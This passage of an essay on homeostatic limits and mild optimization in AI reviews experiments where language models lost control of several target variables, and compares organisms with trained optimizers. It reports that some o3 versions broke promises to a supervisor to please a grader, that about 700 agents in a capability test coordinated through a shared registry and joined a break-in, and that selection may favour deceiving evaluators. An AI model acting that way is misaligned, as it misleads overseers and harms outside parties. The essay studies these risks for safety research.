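At step 99, the model earned 325 points for what it added and lost more than 100,000 because B was so far above its target. It still kept A under control by adding a few units whenever A fell too low, so the problem with B was not a general breakdown.

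The game with two growing totals has diminishing returns, so a unit earns less when added to the larger total, and a separate penalty applies when the totals drift apart. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku had them almost equal after seven steps, at 149 and 151. It then shifted its harvest toward the first total, and from step 11 it put all 10 units there at every step. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. Under the game's formula, the harvest earned about 254 points over the whole trial, compared with 337 for an even split. In the last step, the harvest earned less than 1 point and the imbalance penalty was 460.

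The failures with the renewable resource were milder. In one trial, GPT-4o mini began to harvest 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation when the stock was about 12, and continued until the end, even though the stock had reached its maximum of 20. At that level, it could have harvested 5 units at every step and the stock would still have recovered fully.

Some trials went well throughout, but it is harder to tell how often the models failed, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish all the raw data without reporting failure rates. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the pattern, since failures begin at different steps and may affect either variable. That is a good reason to print individual trials, but someone could still count the trials in which a variable ended, say, 50 units above its target. Such a count would allow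 comparison with newer models.

### Learners in a grid

Pihlakas has also built a set of harder tests, in which an agent has to move around to find what it needs. *From homeostasis to resource sharing* (Pihlakas, 2025) reports the latest results. Joel Pyykkö co-authored earlier versions of the paper.

The agent lives on a 5-by-5 grid with food, and some tests add water, coins, dangerous tiles or a second agent. Pihlakas compared several learning algorithms and GPT-4o mini with a random agent and an agent that follows simple handwritten rules. Each learning algorithm trained for about a million steps in each of 100 trials. GPT-4o mini had a single trial, with one practice episode of 400 steps. The table gives average scores for tests in which the layout changed between episodes. The scores for the algorithms DQN and PPO are for their simplest network.

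| Test | Random | DQN | PPO | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat as much as possible | 0.85 | 19.88 | 6.14 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| Eat, avoid dangerous tiles | −1.15 | 19.47 | −0.98 | 19.85 | 19.89 |
| Keep food in range | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.28 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| Keep food and water in range | −181.76 | −182.10 | −184.48 | −185.50 | 16.12 |
| Eat without exhausting the food | 9.04 | 1.03 | 4.67 | 1.05 | 0.64 |

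DQN and GPT-4o mini were nearly perfect when more food was always better. When too much food also counted as bad, neither did noticeably better than chance. The handwritten rules scored well, so the goal was again achievable. Keeping the layout fixed raised DQN's food score from about −91 to −73, still far below the handwritten rules' 8.20.

These scores don't show that the agents ate too much, because some of them may have starved. With food alone, GPT-4o mini scored exactly −92.75, and so did two agents trained with a third algorithm, A2C, on a fixed layout. With food and water, all three scored exactly twice that. Agents that overate by different amounts would be unlikely to get identical scores, whereas an agent that never ate or drank would get the same score every time.

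In the last test, food spread over the grid if the agent left enough of it to regrow. The random agent did best by accident, because it took a while to find any food, which gave the food time to spread. The agent that followed handwritten rules ate whenever it was hungry and did worst. As with Bali's rice, taking less at first left more to harvest later.

### Maximizing, imitating or failing to control

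Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the language models' failures to those of a runaway optimizer. One explanation they consider is that the models fall back on maximization when they are uncertain, because reinforcement learning usually treats more reward as better. The games might encourage this because they give a point for every unit added, as well as setting a target range. A model that attended only to the points would keep adding units.

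The amounts added don't fit this explanation well. The game with two targets has no upper limit on additions, so a model maximizing B could have added a million units at once, but GPT-4o mini added 15, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. In another trial, B was already more than 200 units too high when the model added 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 over eight steps. A maximizer would have had no reason to reduce its additions, and a competent controller would have added nothing.

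Both sequences look much more like a model continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers. Language models learn to predict what comes next in a text, and after 15, 20 and 25 the most natural continuation is 30. The same tendency would explain the rotation of 2, 3 and 4 in the harvesting game and, in one trial with two totals, the shift from 5 and 5 to 4 and 6, then 3 and 7, and finally 0 and 10. Pihlakas and colleagues cite experiments by Thomas Schmied and others, who also found that language models tend to repeat frequent actions. A later abstract of *BioBlue* presents this as the leading hypothesis but doesn't explain why the failures appear only with several objectives. A model with one target also has earlier answers it could imitate, and it mostly didn't fail.

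Another of their hypotheses concerns how developers combine rewards in training. If developers simply add rewards up, 10 units of one good are worth as much as 5 units of each of two, so a model has no reason to balance them. Three Laws, a research collective that now publishes this line of work, released an agenda in December 2025 for training models with diminishing returns and target ranges instead. Simple addition could explain why a model neglects one total in the game where two totals compete for 10 units. It doesn't explain the runaway variable in the game with two targets, because that game requires no trade-off, and driving B 10,000 units above its target scores very badly even when all the rewards are added up.

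Weak control skill probably contributes as well. An explicit hint to balance the two totals notably improved performance, though some trials still failed. Small models from 2024 also lost track of long tasks that had no target ranges. Pihlakas and colleagues cite Vending-Bench, in which Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had language models run a simulated vending machine. Every model failed in some runs, for example by misreading delivery schedules or forgetting orders, and the failures weren't clearly connected to the models' memory filling up. If long tasks in general were too hard for these models, managing two variables may have been enough to make them rely on their previous answers, in which case weak skill determines when the failure begins and imitation determines its form.

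A few changes to the games could help distinguish between the explanations. An experimenter could delete the history, since the current state contains almost everything a model needs for a good decision. The drift should then largely disappear if imitation causes it, but persist if the models default to maximizing. In the second case, removing the point for each added unit should reduce the drift. Running the same games on current models would show whether the problem was mostly a lack of skill. If current models succeeded, that would be good news about the models but little evidence about target ranges as a safety measure, because the one-target game already showed that a model can follow such a range when the task is easy enough.

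## How far organisms resemble trained optimizers

Organisms keep many variables in range at once, while the language models in *BioBlue* often lost control of two. A designer might reasonably want to copy whatever organisms do. But organisms are evidence about AI only through an argument from analogy, which runs roughly like this:

1. An organism depends on many things, and too much of any of them harms it.
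2. Organisms survive because they keep these things within limits and maximize none of them.
3. A trained optimizer resembles an organism in the respects that matter.
4. Therefore an optimizer that pushes its objective without limit will also do harm, and limiting how hard it optimizes will prevent that harm.

Premise 2 is doubtful because selection that maximizes fitness can produce the limits. Premise 3 is vaguer because it leaves open which similarities between organisms and trained optimizers matter.

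### The feature that carries the conclusion

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), nobody has found a general rule that separates good analogies from bad ones. Counting similarities doesn't work, because many of them are irrelevant. In 1966, the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed three requirements: the two systems must share observable features, those features must be causally linked to the one being inferred, and the second system must have every essential feature of the first. Physicists used to compare heat to a flowing fluid. In Hesse's view, the comparison became unacceptable once they found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

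Paul Bartha's later account doesn't require observable likeness, and which differences matter depends on the argument being made. Someone who argues by analogy should first explain why the known features produce the inferred one in the familiar case, then check whether the new case lacks anything the explanation needs. On this test, it is irrelevant that animals have cells and models have parameters. Bateson's calcium example doesn't help much, because he doesn't explain why too much calcium is toxic. His giant horse example is more useful. The horse fails because its weight, skin and windpipe depend on one another and grow at different rates.

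Judging by the horse example, the best candidate for a shared feature is that value depends on many interacting variables, only some of which are in the objective. Suppose a school cook has ten hours to divide between making lunches tasty and making them nourishing, and the school scores only taste. The table compares two ways the lunches' true value might depend on how the cook divides those hours.

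| Hours on taste and nourishment | Value if the two multiply | Value if the two add up |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 8 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 and 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 8 and 2 | 16 | 10 |
| 10 and 0 | 0 | 10 |

If the two multiply, more attention to taste helps at first and then does harm, as in overoptimization. If they add up, a cook who maximizes taste does no harm. The harm also disappears if the score includes both, since a maximizer would then choose five hours of each. A large number of variables therefore leads to this harm only if they compete for something limited, one can't make up for another, and the score leaves some of them out.

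Many trained systems probably meet these conditions. For instance, a chatbot's usefulness depends on both candour and friendliness, but a thumbs-up mostly measures friendliness. But the calculation doesn't depend on anything specific to animals or computers. The harm follows directly wherever the conditions hold, and organisms are only another example of it.

The comparison can still suggest what to investigate. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, then called for an experiment to test whether lightning was also attracted to metal points.

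Another part of the conclusion is that a limit will prevent the harm. This may not hold for a trained system, since limits work in organisms partly because of other features, which the system may lack.

### Who suffers when a limit is crossed

An animal that overheats or runs out of oxygen dies, however much food it has and whatever it was trying to do. In training, a limit is usually a term in a score, and a large enough reward can outweigh it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) analyses an agent that weighs its task against a rule of conduct using fixed weights. If such an agent breaks the rule with probability 1/(1 + exp(5 − *s*)), where *s* is the value of the task, it does so about 5 percent of the time when *s* is 2, half the time when *s* is 5, and more than 99 percent of the time when *s* is 10.

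The trained system may also never adopt the limit as a goal, and may instead have learned only what scored well. Minai (2025), like Heylighen, notes in *Position Paper* that language models lack the self-preserving drives of animals.

Death removes animals that stray too far, whether or not they value their limits. Training similarly changes the parameters that led to a bad score, usually much faster. Developers can also enforce some limits from outside, for example with a pump that cannot deliver more than a set dose. The model controlling the pump can't exceed that limit to get a higher score unless it can alter the pump. Brennan and colleagues find that a hard prohibition is useful when a single violation could end a deployment, but that a mistaken one can be harmful because experience cannot correct it.

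This reply works for limits that someone can state and enforce, but a deeper difference remains. An organism's limits mostly protect the organism, whereas people want an AI's limits to protect everyone else. An animal that takes in too much calcium gets sick, so selection would favor some control over calcium. A fox stops eating when it is full, but that does not help the hens it has already killed. If a menu program feeds children badly, the children get sick and the program is unharmed. Bodies are therefore weaker evidence for limits that protect others.

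### Sensors and proxies

Developers score a model on a stand-in for what they want, and bodies also rely on stand-ins, although they appear to measure what they regulate. The urge to breathe comes mainly from rising carbon dioxide and only weakly from falling oxygen. The two normally occur together, but swimmers who breathe very fast before a dive lower their carbon dioxide and can faint underwater from lack of oxygen without having felt short of air.

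Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) note in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* that hunger encouraged our ancestors to take in enough energy, but in rich countries more people now die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation. In this respect, organisms resemble trained systems more closely than they first seem to.

The similarity between organisms and trained optimizers doesn't favour target ranges, though. People overeat even though appetite has a stopping point, because the fullness signal developed around different food. A target range protects an organism only as well as its sensor tracks the quantity that matters. A homeostatic agent with a faulty sensor would likewise hold the reading steady while the real quantity drifted.

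Bodies have the advantage of redundancy. Stomach stretching and hormones from the gut and fat all affect hunger, so a fault in one signal need not be disastrous. AI designers could copy this by using several separate measurements, although this would help little if they all shared the same error.

### Where the ranges come from

The range for blood calcium evolved through selection on an enormous number of animals, but no comparable process has set the number of trades an automated fund should make in a day. A designer who gives an agent a target range for a new task needs another basis for the numbers, and a badly chosen range could do as much harm as a badly chosen score.

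Designers have other sources of information. Engineers test materials until they break, and doctors run trials of different doses. Quantilizers and KL penalties use records of what people or earlier models have done. Brennan and colleagues study another source, the rewards an agent receives. In each kind of situation, their agent counts how often it is rewarded for the task and how often for following the rule of conduct, and adjusts its choices to match. They call this socialization when the rewards come from people. With enough experience, the agent settles on the trade-offs those people reward.

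Later training can undo this. Suppose people have rewarded conduct 99 times and the task once, and the agent chooses each in proportion to how often it was rewarded. It then chooses the task, breaking the rule, 1 percent of the time. After 20 more rounds that reward only the task, it breaks the rule 21 times in 120, or 17.5 percent of the time. The two choices would become equally likely after 98 such rounds. A long record therefore protects well against a complete reversal, but violations become frequent much sooner. An agent that forgets old experience has less protection. Brennan and colleagues also ran experiments with small neural networks, but say that these do not establish how deployed language models behave.

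A trained agent learns whatever its surroundings reward, including bad conduct. The ranges that organisms evolved have the same weakness, since they suit the conditions their ancestors survived. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), recommends copying only selected properties of the brain, because a copy of the whole would include our biases and our capacity for war. For evolved ranges, this would mean testing each borrowed mechanism on the new task before relying on it.

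### Bodies and copies

An animal can eat only so much, and it tires, ages and dies. Minai expects a general AI agent to have vast computing resources and perhaps a far longer lifespan than a human. This difference weakens any safeguard that relies on effort using up an agent's limited resources. He also argues that such an agent could out-think people and that continual learning could erase the good behaviour it started with.

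An organism's body limits how much it can consume, but not how much its population can. One locust eats a couple of grams of plants a day, while a swarm can strip a region. Because organisms multiply, biology offers evidence about copying AI agents, and Brennan and colleagues adapt a model from evolutionary theory to study it. In their example, the environment rewards pursuing a task in 80 percent of generations and observing a rule in the other 20 percent. All copies of an agent face the same conditions, and those that choose wrongly leave no successors.

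A copy that always pursues the task has the best chance of success, 80 percent. But if every copy does so, the whole lineage disappears the first time the environment rewards the rule. The lineage grows fastest in the long run if 80 percent of its copies pursue the task and 20 percent observe the rule, even though a copy choosing at random in those proportions succeeds only 68 percent of the time. If each successful copy leaves two successors, a lineage with this mixture grows by about 21 percent per generation, while one that is split evenly doesn't grow at all.

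The extreme policy is best for a single copy but ruinous for its lineage, which resembles Bateson's argument. But the mixture of policies across copies still results from maximizing growth, and each copy follows one policy entirely. The argument also depends on extinction being permanent. A developer who has saved the model can restart a lost lineage, so software may not face the pressure that favors a mixture.

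Other models of selection among AI systems give less reason to expect restraint. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) replaces random mutation with AIs that design their successors. If fitness has an upper bound and a further technical condition holds, fitness concentrates on the highest value the designs can reach. If deceiving human evaluators also helps an AI spread, selection favours deception along with ability.

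*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) considers AI copies that serve people in ways that reduce their own replication. If self-serving copies receive the same rewards from people, selection never favours service, even when service helps the human population thrive. If serving copies receive enough extra reward to make up for the lost replication, selection favours full service. Software lacks the limits a body imposes and is limited instead by what people reward and pay for.

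### Training gently and choosing gently

The analogy also treats a trained system as having a single degree of optimization. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) separated the process that trains a system from any search the system itself carries out. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches through options for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a good design, but the cap itself does not search. A learned optimizer does, and its objective may differ from the one it was trained on. For example, if all the doors in a training maze are red, an agent trained to reach doors might learn to seek red things and later walk past a blue door.

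In 2019 the evidence that ordinary training could produce such a search was limited. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later described one in detail, in a network that had learned Sokoban. In this puzzle the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The network's designers had not built in a planner, but it stored future moves in particular parts of its memory and extended routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a route ran into an obstacle, a negative signal travelled back along it and erased the last few steps, so another route could take over.

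In a neural network trained to play Sokoban, clearing the parts of memory that held plans reduced the success rate by 57.6 percent, while clearing the other parts reduced it by 10.5 percent. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after researchers made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. The network seems to have had the intended objective, and it poses no danger. But the experiment shows that training can produce a search that nobody programmed, and that a simple change can extend this search well beyond the training conditions.

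Stopping training early or adding a KL penalty limits how far training moves the parameters or the outputs, but doesn't set the rule the finished system uses to choose. A canteen program trained gently could still search very hard for menus that serve some goal it picked up during training. A KL penalty would discourage this where the resulting menus looked unusual during training, but it gives much weaker protection in situations that training never covered. Intense training can also produce a system that doesn't search at all. Applying an exact quantilizer to the finished system's actions avoids part of the problem, because its cost bound holds whatever goal the system has.

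Evidence about what trained language models aim for is less direct. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a stage of reinforcement learning for capability, without safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grading program rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

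| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the versions also sided increasingly with the grader over users and developers during training, though the trend varied between tests. The method can't distinguish a model that values a grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it as a means to something else. It also provides no evidence of an internal search like the one in Sokoban, and the results may not hold for models with safety training.

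A model that had come to follow its grader would stay within a target range as long as it believed the grader was checking. During training, it would look exactly like a model that had adopted the range as a goal.

### What evolution does to Bateson's argument

Humans are the usual example of a learned optimizer. Evolution selected for reproduction, but people want pleasure, love and knowledge. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that these goals correlated with having more offspring where humans evolved, but that people today use contraception, and that a taste for sweet food, which once helped them find scarce nutrition, now makes them overweight.

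Critics object to using this example to predict that AI training will fail. The blog post *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that evolution selects genomes, which can hardly specify an abstract goal for an adult brain, whereas training adjusts the finished system directly. It accepts only the weak conclusion that a selected system's goals can differ from the criterion used to select it. Hubinger and colleagues claimed little more, calling evolution an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such systems can exist.

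Even the weak conclusion is a problem for Bateson's argument, because it applies in both directions. Strong selection for reproduction gave animals limited appetites, but Bateson himself says that competition gives some people an unlimited desire for money. If creatures with bounded needs can acquire an unbounded goal within a lifetime, training a model on bounded rewards does not ensure bounded goals.

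The post *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training to dog breeding, since developers choose both the examples and the rewards. Dogs, it notes, have lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. The post presents this as mildly encouraging but warns that a superintelligent dog might still want a world that suits dogs.

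Breeding supports the argument about too much optimization better than wild animals do, because breeders are designers who select animals by a score. Chicken breeders selected for fast growth, and many of the resulting birds had trouble walking or died of heart failure. Bateson's imaginary oversized horse has the same problem. The breeders' score included weight but not the strength of the legs and heart that have to support it, and the argument depends on this kind of omission. Breeders can respond by selecting less strongly for growth, or by adding leg strength and heart health to the score and selecting as strongly as before. Only the first is mild optimization, and we can't tell from the birds' suffering which works better.

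### One agent and a whole system

Bateson wrote mainly about whole systems, such as a body, a village or an island, while satisficing, quantilization and KL penalties govern how one agent chooses. Moderation at one level doesn't guarantee it at the other. A thousand fishing boats that each stop at a reasonable catch can still empty a sea of fish. Conversely, Lansing's simulated rice farmers each sought a better harvest, yet the system came into balance.

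Brennan and colleagues describe a capability test at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, in which about 1,200 AI agents each had an isolated computer and a cybersecurity task. The agents found a software registry that they could all reach and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Programmers routinely upload files to registries, so a limit on unusual actions by individual agents might not have stopped them from using the registry to communicate.

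O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply satisficing to society. They argue that an economy devoted to endless growth is likely to produce AI that also pursues growth at the expense of people and the environment. By satisficing they mean meeting several thresholds at once, with no surplus in one making up for a shortfall in another, and taking no single objective to an extreme. This is closer to Bateson's idea of many needs than to Simon's animal, which stops at the first acceptable meal.

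The economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut" is a guide to resource use. Its inner ring represents what people need, such as health and education, and its outer ring represents environmental limits. Humanity already exceeds seven of the nine limits. Resource use should fall between the rings, high enough to meet needs and low enough to respect the limits. In one hypothetical scenario, AI improves health and education and reduces nutrient pollution, but worsens employment, equality, climate change and water use. A single measure such as economic output could hide these losses.

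O'Neill and colleagues propose caps on data centres' energy use, budgets for computing, and taxes on environmental damage. They prefer caps to efficiency alone because of the rebound effect, in which people use a process more when it becomes more efficient. They also want public or not-for-profit ownership of the leading laboratories, and they favour AI tools over agents that act on their own.

Software lacks a limit on strength that doesn't depend on the system's goals. A cap on computing would restore one, but it would be loose. The group estimated that from 2022 to 2024, the smallest model that could pass a certain knowledge test halved in size every 3.3 months. If that rate continued and computing needs fell in proportion to size, a fixed budget could run about twelve times as many such models after a year.

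O'Neill and colleagues suggest that a disaster is harder to imagine if people ask an AI to bring the world into the Doughnut than if they ask it to maximize economic output. But they give no rule by which a single model would choose among plans, no way to train it, and no procedure for cases in which two thresholds conflict. A powerful agent might meet every environmental limit by confining people to their homes, if none of its thresholds covered freedom of movement. It might also spend enormous effort making sure it had met every threshold. And a publicly owned laboratory could stay within its computing budget while training a model to maximize a faulty score.
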